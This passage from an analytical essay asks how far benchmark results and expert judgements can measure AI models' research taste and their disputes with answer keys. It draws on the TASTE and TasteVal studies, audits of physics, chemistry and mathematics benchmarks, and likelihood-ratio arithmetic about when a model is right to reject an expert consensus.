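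Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced the same difficulty in *TASTE*, which tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so they used the opinions of ten experienced safety researchers. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring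 model about 41%.

In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so small differences between models mean little.

The researchers' 77% agreement rate doesn't show how often they are right. If each of them independently picked the better proposal 87% of the time, two of them would agree about 77% of the time. But they could agree just as often because they all liked a fashionable method that didn't work. A model that correctly rated that method lower might then score below 50%. A model that couldn't judge proposals at all could get a similar score by chance, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result isn't evidence that it judges proposals better than the researchers do.

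Some evidence about the models' judgement doesn't depend on the researchers being right. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The order has nothing to do with quality, so at least part of the disagreement was noise. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

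A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also questioned the labels. The commenter calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

If someone carries out the research, the results can be used to judge the model's answers instead of the experts' opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same eight AI research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. The models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

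This doesn't mean that the models were right and the researchers wrong in TASTE, because in TasteVal the model solves a given problem, whereas in TASTE it judges which proposals are worth pursuing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Results are also least useful for judging the choice of question, because nobody sees the results of studies that weren't done.

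### From one expert to a consensus

In the first six rows of the table, someone examined the disputes case by case or rechecked the answers. In the last two, the experts' opinion was both one side of the dispute and the standard for settling it.

| What the model contradicted, or the auditors checked | What decided the matter | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer keys of four physics benchmarks | Review by physics PhD students | Question or key faulty in 143 of 155 disputes, model wrong in 12 |
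| CritPt challenges | Specialists who solved the problems themselves | 21 of 56 challenges faulty, five model errors |
| Chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam | Published research and independent experts | 29% in conflict with the literature |
| FrontierMath problems | Human review after AI-assisted flags | Errors in 42% |
| Statements in published AI papers | The researchers who built the checker | 83% of 316 reports correct |
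| Physicians' decisions in urgent care | Other physicians | AI better in about 65% of visits with unequal scores |
| Economists' most common vote | The vote itself | Best model matched it 65% of the time, individual economists 52% |
| Safety researchers' preferences | Other researchers' preferences | Best model matched 60%, researchers an estimated 77% |

The audits of answer keys mainly change the estimated base rate of expert error. Before the FrontierMath audit, someone relying on the earlier review would have put the chance of an error in a given problem at 5%. If a model with a likelihood ratio of ten had then disputed the answer, they would have raised that estimate to about 34%. Starting from the audit's figure of 42%, the same dispute would have raised it to about 88%, even though the model is equally reliable in both cases.

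The physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. GPT-5.6 Sol disputed the answer key on 86 faulty questions and 8 sound ones. If all the unaudited answers were sound, the exam had 86 faulty and 116 sound physics questions. On that assumption, the model disputed every faulty question and about 7% of the sound ones, a ratio of about 14. If some of the unaudited questions were also faulty, the ratio was lower.

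The paper checker was right nearly as often, but for a different reason, which is that it rarely objected to correct statements. The base rate of mistakes is low because most statements in a paper are correct. Suppose each of the 60 papers contained 1,000 statements that could have been wrong. The checker made about 4.4 correct and 0.9 incorrect reports per paper. If it found 60% of the mistakes, as in the test with planted errors, each paper contained about 7.3 mistakes. The checker then objected to 60% of the wrong statements and only about 0.09% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 670. With only 200 statements per paper, the ratio would still be about 130.

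A likelihood ratio above 99, the threshold when experts err only 1% of the time, is therefore possible. But the checker reached it by finding slips, which usually conflict with something else on the page or with other experts' writing. When a whole field shares an error, the rest of the page and the other experts' writing mostly contain it too, so a model that is excellent at finding slips may be no better than chance at finding shared errors.

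Most of these audits also could not have detected cases where the model was right and the expert consensus was wrong, because the physics reviewers and doctors judged its answers by what their fields already accept. If GPT-5.6 Sol had correctly contradicted an established law, the physics reviewers would probably have recorded a model error. Tests that use mathematical proofs or forecasts of unpublished experiments can avoid this problem, because they don't rely on expert opinion to decide who was right.

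Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio of about 14 also held for a well-tested consensus, the model would usually be wrong to disagree with it. If the consensus were wrong 1% of the time, the model would be right to reject it in about 13% of disputes, compared with 91% for the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If the consensus were wrong 0.1% of the time, the model would be right to reject it in about 1.4% of disputes.
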